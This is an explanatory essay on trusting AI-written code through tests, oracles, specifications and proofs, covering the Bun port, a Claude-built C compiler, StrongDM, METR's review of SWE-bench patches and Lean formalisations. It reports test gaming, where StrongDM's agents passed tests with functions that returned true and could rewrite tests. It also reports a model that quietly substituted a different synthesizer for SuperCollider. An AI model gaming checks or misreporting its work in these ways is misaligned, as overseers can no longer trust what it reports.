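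With hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different failure. The Linux kernel was harder because it was one huge task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this with comparison testing, using GCC, the long-established open-source compiler, as the oracle:

1. The test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with GCC and the remainder with Claude's compiler.
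2. If the resulting kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled its share of the files correctly.
3. If the kernel failed, the test program moved some of Claude's files over to GCC and tried again, which narrowed down the files that could be causing the problem.

Different agents could now look for different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

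The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used Clang compiler, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026). But the compiler can't build every project, and it still relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. The programs it produces also run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off, a flaw that tests for correct results would not reveal.

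Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to stop this, but they didn't fully solve the problem. He once tested companies' products for security holes, and he is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never verified themselves. He writes that when agents work alone, it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done.

### Two projects without code review

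StrongDM, a security company, went further in July 2025 by setting up a three-person team with the rule that people must neither write nor review code. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team's agents had passed narrow tests by writing functions that simply returned `true`, and that an agent could also rewrite any test stored with the code. The team therefore came to rely on scenarios, which it often stored separately from the code.

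Much of the team's software itself uses language models, so its behaviour can vary from run to run. Instead of a pass or a fail, the team measures what it calls satisfaction:

*satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs*

A language model can do the judging. The measure suits a chatbot better than it suits access control, where one run that gives a stranger access could matter more than a thousand good ones. Willison (2026), who visited StrongDM's AI team in October 2025, reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the team's software managed people's permissions across several connected services. Security software is the last thing he would expect a company to build from unreviewed code.

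To test this software, the team had agents build imitations of Okta, Jira, Slack and three Google services from the services' public documentation. The team could then run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real services. It also required each imitation to work with the popular software libraries that programmers use to connect to the real service, which provided an oracle that the team had not written itself.

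It is less clear who wrote the scenarios. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no human wrote the tests or built the imitations, but StrongDM says people define what the system should do and which scenarios it has to handle. Both accounts could be true if people choose the situations and agents turn them into tests, but the quality of the tests would then be limited by how well the agents understand each situation.

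One tool StrongDM's team has released contains about 32,000 lines of code. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. Willison calculates that this comes to $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the method far less interesting at that price. McCarthy gives no figures for defects, so StrongDM's example shows that a company is willing to work this way, but not how well the method works.

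In *Software 2.0*, Aaron Stannard gives a more cautious account of a program whose code he rarely reads. The program, ShellSyntaxTree, breaks bash and PowerShell commands into their parts. An AI assistant called Netclaw uses the result to decide whether it can run a command automatically or has to ask its user first. If ShellSyntaxTree misreads a command, Netclaw could run something the user never approved.

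He thinks three properties make it reasonable not to read the code:

- The task is narrow. The parser works out how a command is put together but doesn't judge whether it is safe, and it gives a warning when a command is too complicated to analyse.
- Checking is cheap. Stannard's team collected thousands of commands that AI models had issued in Netclaw and adapted them for PowerShell. The parser can work through thousands of test commands in under a minute, so every change faces the whole collection.
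- Feedback is quick. Stannard also runs Netclaw, the parser's main user, and adds any mistake he finds there to the tests.

Stannard reports that changes cause regressions, though he doesn't count them, and that a day or two of work with agents is usually enough to analyse the failures. He calls his method verification rather than testing because it tries to be exhaustive, but he accepts that no collection of commands can include every possible one. Commands from ordinary use are also unlikely to include one that an attacker has designed to confuse the parser. He advises reading most AI-written code. Applications with user data, passwords and connections to other systems are too hard to check with little effort.

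### Where the oracles came from

| Project | Size | Time and cost | Source of the oracle | What broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | 535,496 lines of Zig | 11 days, about $165,000 | Bun's existing tests | 19 known regressions, since fixed |
| C compiler | About 100,000 lines | Two weeks, just under $20,000 | Existing test suites and GCC, plus new tests from Carlini | New features often broke old ones |
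| StrongDM | About 32,000 lines in one released tool | $1,000 a day per engineer as a suggested minimum | New scenarios, with existing libraries to check the imitations | No figures |
| Shell parser | Not stated | One run of about 2.5 days and continuing | Commands from real use, with expected results | Regressions, not counted |

In the two cases with the best evidence, most of the oracle existed before the AI started work. Bun's tests recorded years of decisions about what Bun should do, and GCC already compiled Linux correctly. If Claude misunderstood what either program was for, a test was likely to fail. Stannard's collection of commands came from real use and grew with the parser. StrongDM had to write its own scenarios, and its results are the hardest to judge.

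Existing tests can also help with new features. Bun 1.4 passes 1,517 more tests from the suite for Node.js, an older rival that Bun tries to match, so Node's developers had in effect written part of Bun's specification.

In his posts on Bun, Willison quotes the programmer Paul Dix, who thinks people underrate the port when they call it simple because the agents had an oracle to check their work against. Dix thinks AI can produce and refine very complex software for anyone who can build a system to verify it. That system may already exist for a port, but a team with a new product has to decide what the program should do in thousands of situations before it has anything to test against.

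### Specifications in ordinary language

GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro help teams make some of those decisions in ordinary language. A user describes a feature, and a model helps turn the description into requirements, then a technical design or plan, then a list of tasks. The user can correct each document before the model writes the code.

An essay from O'Reilly describes this kind of development as a loop. The team writes a specification, plans the work, has the code written and checks the result. It updates the specification whenever a check fails or it becomes clearer what users want. Drew Breunig's tool Plumb helps developers trace the decisions behind the current version through its specifications, tests and conversations with AI. The essay suggests that specifications could probably replace code review, which it considers expensive for what it finds. It adds that reviewers can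 rarely tell from code whether a system will handle growing demand, so the specification should cover that too.

The main objection is that no machine can guarantee that code matches an English document. StrongDM's Attractor is an extreme example. As Willison describes it, the project consists of three specification files and no code, and users give the files to a coding agent of their choice. Two users may get different programs, and the files provide no mechanical way to check whether either program conforms to them.

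A team can avoid this problem by turning the sentences into tests, which also shows which sentences are vague. In Piskala's photo-sharing example, the rule that only the person who uploaded a photo may delete it becomes a test in which one user uploads a photo, another tries to delete it, and the program has to refuse. The rule that the program shrinks images to 1024 pixels is harder to test, because somebody first has to decide whether that means the width, the height or the longer side. If one model makes that choice and writes both the code and the test, the test will probably pass even if the user wanted something else.

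### Asking a model to find the rules

A model can also look for rules in what people have already written. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that reads a Python package's code and documentation, proposes properties that should hold, and then writes and runs property-based tests for them. When a test fails, the agent assesses whether the package or the test is at fault, and when a test passes, whether it checked anything worthwhile. In one run, the agent found that it had wrapped a whole test in code that hid errors. After it removed the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a real bug.

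The agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 popular packages. Of the 50 reports the researchers picked to review, 56% described real bugs and 32% described real bugs worth reporting. The researchers then had the model score all the reports. Among the top-scoring ones, 86% described real bugs and 81% described real bugs worth reporting. A maintainer would have wasted a lot of time on false alarms in the unranked reports, but could find the ranked list useful.

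The researchers sent the packages' maintainers five bug reports with proposed fixes, and three projects accepted the fixes. One of these bugs was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function that should produce only positive random numbers sometimes produced negative ones. The agent found the bug from the simple rule that every result must be positive, but its suggested fix was wrong. The researchers traced the cause to a loss of numerical precision and wrote the fix themselves.

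The maintainers of another package, python-dateutil, rejected the report they received. The agent had assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday, but the package's Julian calendar function returned a different day for some years. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because calendar systems differ. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code depends on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property to test.

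The agent also had the advantage of existing function names and documentation, from which it worked out what the packages should do. It would lack this advantage with new AI-written code, where a model may have written the names and documentation too.

### Testing alongside proof

Keles argued in December 2025 that tests and proofs can also work together. Failing to prove a theorem doesn't show that it is false, so a person or a model can spend a long time trying to prove something that has no proof. Random tests may find a counterexample first. Keles notes that QuickChick, which runs such tests, is one of the three most popular packages for Rocq, the proof language Anthropic used for its no-crash theorems.

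Some properties are also easier to measure than to prove. A program's speed depends on details of the processor, such as how it stores recently used data and how it guesses which instructions will come next. Keles knows of no good general model of these effects, and such a model would have to cover many different machines. A tester can run the program on each machine and time it.

Keles accepts that tests cannot show that a program has no bugs. SQLite, a widely used database, has millions of tests, and researchers still find bugs in it. He also cites a comparison of C compilers on randomly generated programs, which found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in Clang. It found only two in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, and both were in a part that the proof did not cover. These results support proof, but they came from random testing. They also show that even an oracle as good as GCC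 can be wrong.

Code that is easy to reason about in a proof language is often slow. One common representation builds each whole number by adding one to the number before it, so adding a million to a million takes about a million steps. Keles therefore favours *verification-guided development*, in which a team writes a simple version of a program and proves it correct, then writes a fast version for real use. The team runs both on the same random inputs and checks that the outputs match. The simple version gives the team a proven oracle even when the program is new and has no older version to compare against. De Moura also plans to use a slow, simple program as the specification, but he would prove that the two versions always agree. Random tests could miss an input on which they differ, but they work even when the fast version is too complicated to prove correct.

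## The case that code must still be read

A team that accepts a proof or a passing test suite without reading the code assumes that the proof or tests are easier to judge than the code. Some programmers doubt this because they expect a document precise enough to replace the code to be about as hard to read. They also point to faults that people find only by reading the code.

### When a specification turns into code

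The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez, in Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), argues that people who generate programs from documents have only moved the work. Gonzalez's example is Symphony, an OpenAI project that hands out tasks to coding agents, which OpenAI presents as a program generated from a specification. The document lists the fields of the data it stores, gives the start-up procedure as pseudocode, and states how long to wait before retrying a failed task:

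*delay = min(10,000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum delay)*, in milliseconds.

With the default maximum of five minutes, the delay is 10 seconds for attempt 1 and doubles with each attempt until it reaches the maximum at attempt 6. Anyone who wants to specify exactly this behaviour has to write the formula or an equivalent, and checking it in the specification takes as much thought as checking it in the code.

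Gonzalez then followed OpenAI's suggestion and asked Claude Code to use the document to build Symphony in the programming language Haskell. The first result had several bugs. Even when the program ran without errors, it made no progress on a sample task of creating an empty repository. The document was already one-sixth the size of OpenAI's implementation, and Gonzalez thinks that making the document detailed enough to be reliable would bring it closer to the size of the code. Gonzalez also cites the data format YAML. Its specification is very detailed and comes with a test suite, but most YAML software still does not fully follow the specification.

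One failed build in March 2026 is weak evidence, because the model may have caused the failure and models have improved since. YAML is a better example, but it shows that programmers can fail to follow even a detailed specification. That is a reason to check conformance by machine, but it doesn't show that somebody has to read the code.

Gonzalez also relies on the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who rejected programming in everyday language in his essay *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. Dijkstra argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal, and that later progress depended on formal symbols. He also argued that giving instructions in English would make the machine's job much harder without necessarily making the person's job easier. This is a serious objection to the English documents that tools like Spec Kit and Kiro produce, but it does not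 apply to a postcondition or a Lean theorem, which uses the kind of notation Dijkstra preferred.

Brooker (2025) replies that nobody has to get everything right in a single English specification. Developers have always worked out what a program should do through conversation, with an occasional example or piece of code, and a model can now take part. A user who sees [1,2,3,4] can say they expected [1,3,4], and the model can try again. This corrects the mistakes a user notices, but the decisions end up spread across a long conversation, so a later reviewer has nothing short to read.

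Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, rejects the claim that a detailed specification is code. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* describes a specification as a set of possible programs, of which the code is only one. For example, a client's request for a web page that converts miles to kilometres does not say whether to multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. If the client would be happy with any of these, the specification is sufficient despite the missing details. If not, the client can *refine* it by adding a requirement that rules out some of the programs.

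Wayne is right that the two are different, but the difference can be very small. The remove-all request can be met with one line of Python, `[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]`, which contains the same condition as Lahiri's two-line postcondition. A specification saves reading when a correct result is easier to describe than to compute, as with the maximum of a list or the zlib theorem. In much business software, though, the rules make up most of the program. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) gives the example of the French national railway, whose payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates. A specification of that payroll has to include every rate.

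Wayne's definition also assumes that the programmer makes a reasonable attempt. A converter that secretly mines cryptocurrency could do everything the client asked for, but Wayne does not count it as a reasonable attempt. People can usually make this assumption about a colleague. Sceptics are less willing to make it about unread code from a model. Proof checking cannot rely on it at all, so a formal specification would have to rule out the mining explicitly.

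### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues mainly argued that mathematicians gain confidence in a new proof as they explain it to each other, restate it in their own words, generalise it and use the result elsewhere. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. It stood for 11 years until Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw.

De Millo and colleagues compared a specification to a theorem, the program to its proof, and formal verification to the full logical derivation that mathematicians assume exists but almost never write out. By this comparison, the program is the part that people should read and discuss.

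De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and comes back to find a 20,000-line verification and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would read those 20,000 lines. The programmer would know that the code was formally correct, but not how it would behave outside the limits it was designed for. They also worried that people who trusted the message would remove other safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because verified programs should not have any.

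The three computer scientists did not expect any real program to get that message. Anthropic's no-crash proofs for 123 libraries showed that they were wrong. They also saw no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original. That may still be true, but it matters less when a model can redo the proof, as Curve plans to do whenever its code changes.

Their argument about readers is somewhat weaker now too. Kempe's mistake survived because people were judging the proof, whereas a proof checker would have stopped at the faulty step. Many programs rely on the checker and the processor models, so many people have a reason to study them. The objection still holds for a specification of one company's billing rules, which may get only two or three readers and which nobody else will use or generalise.

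De Millo and colleagues also argued that proving a program meets its specification is useful only if the two were independent to begin with, a problem that remains even if proofs become easier to produce. In practice, a team that finds a failure changes one to fit the other. De Millo and colleagues thought such changes were necessary, but each one makes the program and specification less independent.

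*The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) returns to the 1979 paper because AI has made verification popular again. Gavran gives three reasons for the revival: AI agents leave a gap in people's understanding of the code, they make verification faster, and once writing code is quick, the remaining gains come from making it correct. When De Millo and colleagues wrote in 1979, the alternative to an unread proof was a program that at least its author understood. If nobody has read the code either, the proof may be the best evidence a team has.

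### Patches that passed the tests

The best evidence that reviewers object to code that passes its tests comes from *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The paper uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model proposes a patch (a change to the code), and an automated grader tests it.

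METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the problems. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project's main version. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which patches people had written.

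The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR treated this as the highest score a model could reasonably reach, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the automated grader scored the models an average of 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers did. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the noise in their decisions.

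The maintainers objected to some patches because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Other patches broke unrelated code or did not solve the original problem, which better tests could have caught. Ordinary tests cannot catch poor structure, because they only check what the code does. Poor structure still matters to the people who change the code later, although it may matter less if models make most of the changes.

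The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that did not work properly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet later improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote considerably lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

In an earlier, smaller study, METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 much larger tasks. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the newer study. The staff reviewed four patches that passed the tests, and none was ready to merge.

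Neither study shows that AI systems cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, and the gap between merge scores and test scores could have grown or shrunk since then. Merge scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was not statistically significant when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release.

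The 68% figure also weakens the case for relying on reading code. Experienced maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted. They worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and on average they thought the human patches were 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the objections must have been small. Still, one reviewer's rejection is much less reliable evidence of a bug than a failed test.

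### How much human reviewers catch

Reading code can reveal problems that nobody would have thought to test for. LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) describes how Sam Aaron, who created the music-programming tool Sonic Pi, asked a model to make the SuperCollider sound engine run inside a web browser. Half an hour later he had a working demo, which would have passed a test that only checked for sound. But the model had failed to get SuperCollider running and had quietly built a different synthesizer.

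Comparing the demo's output with SuperCollider's would probably have exposed the substitution, even if nobody had predicted it. A new program has no original to compare against, and people rarely write down requirements that seem too obvious to mention.

The classic figures on how well reading code works come from the software quality researcher Capers Jones, who reported in 2008 that formal inspections found 60–65% of hidden defects, while most forms of testing found about 30%. A formal inspection is an organised group reading of the code, which takes much longer than a typical review today. The 30% applies to one form of testing at a time. If three forms each found 30% of the defects independently, together they would find 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In practice they would tend to find the same defects, so the total would be lower, but the gap between inspection and testing is still smaller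 than the individual figures suggest. These are historical figures for code that people wrote, and they may not hold for AI-written code.

They also assume that reviewers have enough time and attention. LeadDev reports that Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, now gets about twice as many proposed changes as a year earlier, with only about 40% more engineers. Its security rules require a person to review every change, and a large backlog is building up. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow there, warns that people who review code all day get tired and start approving everything. Some Honeycomb teams avoid this by guiding the AI together, so that several people follow the code as the AI writes it. The company has found this works best on new projects.

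Code review has purposes besides finding defects. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, cites a 2013 study of code review at Microsoft. Developers there said that finding defects was their main reason for reviewing code, but only 14% of the 570 comments the researchers classified were about defects. In the others, reviewers taught colleagues, shared background knowledge, suggested better approaches or upheld the team's conventions. A proof or a test suite does little of this. Fong-Jones worries that code will go into use without anyone understanding it, including the person who submitted it.

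### When the reader is a model

A model can also read the code without getting tired. It might find *logic bugs*, where software breaks unwritten rules for how it should behave. These bugs rarely cause crashes, so a fuzz test or a no-crash proof will usually miss them. For example, a program that shows one customer another customer's invoice may never crash.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) compared four ways of using models to find logic bugs, both known and previously unreported. It found that the simplest methods worked best.

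This is a good reason to try a simple approach before building a complicated one, but it does not settle whether reading code is better than checking inferred rules. A logic bug is a broken rule, so a model that finds one by reading must rely on some version of the rule, even if it never writes it down. Writing the rule down lets a person reject it if it is wrong, as python-dateutil's maintainers did with the rule about Easter, and lets a test check it again after every change if it is correct. Anthropic had earlier argued that property-based testing suits many of the logic bugs that cause security problems. A team could use both methods by having a model read the code for suspicious behaviour and turning each confirmed finding into a test.

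Models can also be fooled by code that looks right. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a function that converts images between colour formats. Before the conversion, a check compares the image's colour model with the one the function expects. A match normally means that the number of colour channels matches too, which keeps the later memory operations safe. But when a colour profile uses a wildcard value meaning "any", the check passes without comparing the number of channels, and an attacker can use this to get a harmful profile through.

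A model that reads the code traces the normal case, finds no fault in its logic and classifies the function as secure. A human reviewer could easily do the same. A property-based test could require the numbers of channels to match whenever the check passes. That test would fail as soon as it tried the wildcard with the wrong number of channels. Here the written rule works better than reading the code, provided that somebody thinks of the rule and the test generates wildcard values.

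### Reading according to risk

Osmani no longer advises programmers to review every line of AI-generated code, but thinks every change still needs some review and a person responsible for the decision to release it. That person decides whether to read the code closely, leave most of the review to an AI system, or combine the two.

How much code a team can leave unread depends on how hard it is to check the code without reading it and how hard it is to undo a failure the checks miss. A badly placed button is easy to notice and fix, so tests and an AI reviewer may be enough. Code that permanently deletes customers' records needs more care, because fixing a bug later won't bring the records back.

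Osmani, who helps build a code-writing tool and admits to not being neutral, supports this view with figures from Anthropic. An automated reviewer at the company checks nearly every proposed change, and engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. The share of changes that receive substantial comments has risen from 16% to 54%. The reviewer cannot approve changes, so a person still makes the final decision.

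The 1% figure shows that the reviewer raises few false alarms, but not how many bugs it misses. Anthropic got a better idea of that by looking back at past incidents on claude.ai, where it found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Osmani points out that most of these bugs had got past careful people. This suggests that AI review adds something to human review, but it cannot show which is better, because the sample leaves out every bug that a human reviewer caught before it reached users.

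The typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Osmani accepts that nobody can read that much code carefully. Accepting this means giving up the rule that people must read everything, which Trail of Bits still advises. In return, sceptics get careful reading of sensitive code and a person answerable for each release.

Osmani largely agrees with people who favour tests when the change is ordinary, and considers passing tests and trouble-free use a pretty good signal that the code works. Osmani also expects every industry to stop reading most of its code once it has another good reason to trust the code. A machine-checked proof could be such a reason, especially where a failure would be hard to undo, but somebody would still have to read the specification.

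This approach depends on judging a change's risk before reading it closely, which can be difficult. De Millo and colleagues warned that changing a single line can ruin a program in ways nobody can predict, while a large change may have no visible effect. Bun's live reloading broke because of one step inside an assertion that looked harmless. A team can reduce this problem if it judges a change by what the affected code can do, such as move money or delete data, instead of by its size.

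Making someone responsible for a change does not ensure that they understand it either. Honeycomb is debating whether a person may approve a change based on a review by a separate copy of Claude. Osmani would allow this for some changes, as long as the person takes responsibility. But if the change fails, its owner may be reading the code for the first time while customers wait for a fix.

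## How much shorter the reading becomes

A team that accepts code unread has to read something else in its place, and it saves work only if that something is shorter or easier. The *reading ratio* measures the difference in length:

*reading ratio = lines of implementation ÷ lines a person must read to trust it*

With a ratio of 10, a reviewer reads one line for every ten lines of code. With a ratio of 1, the reviewer reads as many lines as the code contains, though the specification may still be easier to follow. The lines to read include every part of the trusted base that the reviewer cannot take for granted, usually the specification, the definitions it uses and the model of the machine. A high ratio is useful only if the specification is strong enough to reject wrong code. For example, the postcondition `true` would give a 10,000-line program a ratio of 10,000, but any result satisfies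 it.

### Why proof length is the wrong figure

The length of a proof doesn't measure how much people have to read, because a proof checker goes through it for them. Discussions of verification often quote this length. Kleppmann gives 23 lines of proof for every line of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, and reasonably uses the figure to show why proofs used to cost too much for most projects.

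The same confusion can make the saving look too large. DeepMind's Signal proof is 6.5 million lines of Lean, about 250 times as long as the 26,000 lines that people have to trust. But without the proof, a reviewer would have read Signal's code, so the saving depends on how long that code is.

Someone reviewing seL4's specification instead of its code would read the abstract specification, which describes what the kernel does for the programs that run on it. The specification is 4,900 lines of Isabelle, a proof language, and the code is 8,700 lines of C, about 1.8 times as many. Isabelle is also wordier than C. The same C code takes 15,000 lines in Isabelle, about three times as many as the specification. By either comparison, the reduction in reading is far smaller than one might expect from the 200,000 lines of proof, and neither comparison includes the models of C and of the processor.

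Besides being shorter, the abstract specification uses sets and lists where the C code uses pointers and packed bits. The seL4 team found the specification faster to reason about.

### Measured sizes

Few projects have published the figures needed to calculate the ratio of specification to code. CompCert, the verified C compiler, had about 42,000 lines of Rocq in 2009, according to its creator, Xavier Leroy. The compiler's algorithms made up 14%, definitions of the languages it works with 10%, and proof the remaining 76%. For a compiler, the language definitions are most of the specification, because the theorem being proved is that a compiled program behaves as its source code should.

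In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) had AI systems write formal models of 11 pieces of real system code. The models are in TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. A TLA+ model lists the system's variables, its starting state and the steps it may take, and a tool then explores every state the model can reach. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, describes a similar model of an ordinary business application, the software that takes card payments in his restaurant.

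| Software | Lines of implementation | Lines of specification or model | Lines of proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove-all function, with Lahiri's postcondition | 2 | 2 | None | 1 |
| Mutex (a lock) in the Asterinas operating system | 186 | 219 | None | 0.8 |
| Ring buffer in Asterinas | 615 | 123 | None | 5.0 |
| Raft in Etcd | 2,159 | 385 | None | 5.6 |
| Leader election in ZooKeeper | 5,360 | 141 | None | 38 |
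| Restaurant payment module | 2,725 | 530 | None | 5.1 |
| CompCert, 2009 | About 5,900 | About 4,200 | About 32,000 | 1.4 |
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 | 4,900 | About 200,000 | 1.8 |

The two programs with proofs have much lower ratios than most of the others. Proving that a kernel meets its specification requires a specification that covers everything the kernel does, while the writer of a model without a proof can leave out anything. CompCert's true ratio is probably somewhat higher than 1.4, because the 4,200 lines include intermediate languages that matter only inside the proof and that a reader could skip.

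Across all 11 systems that Cheng and colleagues used, the ratios run from 0.8 to 41, with a median of 5. Three of the systems implement Raft, a method for keeping several computers' records in agreement, and their ratios are close together, at 5.6, 6.2 and 6.9. The two highest ratios are more suspect, because a very short model may be missing something important. The highest comes from a 100-line model of 4,064 lines of code in a database called Xline. The AI systems were told to leave out details unrelated to behaviour, but Cheng and colleagues also found that the AI systems struggled to model large programs and that few of the models matched the code in fine detail.

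A specification can also be short because it guarantees little. Anthropic's no-crash rule fits in one sentence however long the library is, whereas seL4's specification covers the result of every operation a program can request. Any comparison of ratios has to account for how much each specification guarantees.

Dubray's figures show how much a program's environment can add to the reading. The payment module has 2,725 lines, and a model of its own logic takes 157, for a ratio of 17. But whether the module is correct also depends on the card terminal, the payment company's servers, lost messages, and staff who cancel a sale just as the customer taps a card. Modeling these takes another 373 lines, which lowers the ratio to 5.

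Readers can't safely skip the longer part. Dubray found seven gaps in how the module handled failures, and finding them depended on describing what could fail. He also had an emulator that imitated the payment terminal and servers. But in a single trial, the payment company's own test system returned a response in a form that neither the module nor the emulator was written for, and this made a whole recovery procedure unreachable.

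### What a specification can leave out

A specification is much shorter than the code when the result is simple to describe but the method is complicated. The seL4 scheduler, which decides which thread of work runs next, is a small example. Its abstract specification takes five lines. It collects the threads that are ready to run, picks any one and switches to it, or switches to the idle thread. A more detailed version takes about 20 lines because it keeps a queue for each priority, searches from the highest priority down and removes threads that can no longer run. The C code also has to store those queues efficiently.

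A reader of the five-line version can ignore the queues but won't learn anything about priorities. The kernel could leave an urgent thread waiting indefinitely and still conform to that version. Anyone who cares about the order in which threads run has to read the more detailed version, which saves less reading.

Optimisations are the easiest thing to leave out of a specification, because they can make code several times longer without changing its results. DEFLATE, the compression format that zlib uses, is an example. *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* explains that the standard mainly describes how to decompress data, and that any compressed data that decompresses to the right result complies. The standard therefore needs no extra text to allow a compressor that searches for a long time to make a file slightly smaller, or one that takes the first encoding it finds.

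Decompression allows much less freedom than compression, because valid compressed data has one right result and the standard has to specify how to reach it, down to the order of the bits. De Moura's zlib theorem is so short because it leaves out the format. A theorem that also guaranteed compatibility with other programs would have to include the format, and the reader would have to check the format too.

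### When there is little to leave out

Some code involves so few steps that a specification has little to leave out. A mutex does little more than check whether another thread holds the lock and then take it or wait. The TLA+ model of the Asterinas mutex is longer than the Rust code because it has to track where every thread is at each step. Many benchmark exercises are also this simple. For example, a reader could check the remove-all function as quickly as its postcondition.

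Interfaces also limit how much shorter a specification can be than the code. The seL4 specification describes the exact format of each request, how the kernel encodes its answers and which errors it reports. Programs that run on the kernel depend on these details, so the specification can't summarise them. This is one reason 8,700 lines of code need 4,900 lines of specification.

Business software often consists largely of special cases. In Dubray's payment module, if the bank approves less than the full amount, the payment counts as declined, but anything above the full amount counts as a tip. If a customer taps a card while staff are cancelling, and the charge goes through, the restaurant has to honour it. None of these rules follows from the others, and another restaurant might choose differently. Each rule therefore needs its own line in the specification, much as it does in the code.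 The claim that a detailed specification is code comes closest to the truth for software like this.

A program can contain both kinds of code. An online shop might have a search engine with a short specification and a long implementation, and tax rules whose specification is about as long as their implementation. An average ratio for the whole shop would not show which part takes the most reading.

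### One line for Fermat's Last Theorem

The extreme case comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote one line of the project's Lean code, the statement of the theorem. Claude wrote 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without generated boilerplate, containing 29,511 theorems that lead to that statement.

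A ratio of 13 million to one would again overstate the saving by counting proof as reading. A theorem has no implementation, so a mathematician would otherwise have read the published argument. Anthropic puts Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof at 129 pages, which took specialists months to verify. Replacing those pages with one line is still an enormous saving, though few programs could have such a short specification.

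The reader also has to know what the symbols in that line mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives this version of the statement:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The statement looks right but is false, because `ℕ`, Lean's set of natural numbers, includes zero. Setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 and *n* to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though no valid proof of it can exist.

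A wrong definition can also make a statement too easy to prove. Jireh Loreaux jokes in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), a record of discussions among Lean users, about redefining powers so that every power equals 1. The theorem still looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it now means that 1 + 1 does not equal 1, which takes almost no proof. Loreaux imagines the redefinition hidden somewhere in 500 files, where a reader who checked only the theorem would miss it.

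For Fermat's Last Theorem itself, readers can rely on definitions that many others have already examined. The definitions of numbers, addition and powers all come from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts check. The comparator confirmed that Claude had proved the theorem as stated in Mathlib, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A reader who trusts Mathlib therefore has very little left to check.

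Somebody still has to run the checker, which can take a lot of computing power. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, and he would not vouch for the result until he had compiled it there.

Someone still has to read the statement, however short it is. The Xena post examines 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked Lean code could easily assume so.

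### Thousands of lines for a list of groups

A short theorem can depend on long definitions. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) announced a Lean proof that mathematicians' list of finite simple groups is complete. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's AI agents, directed by its staff, wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

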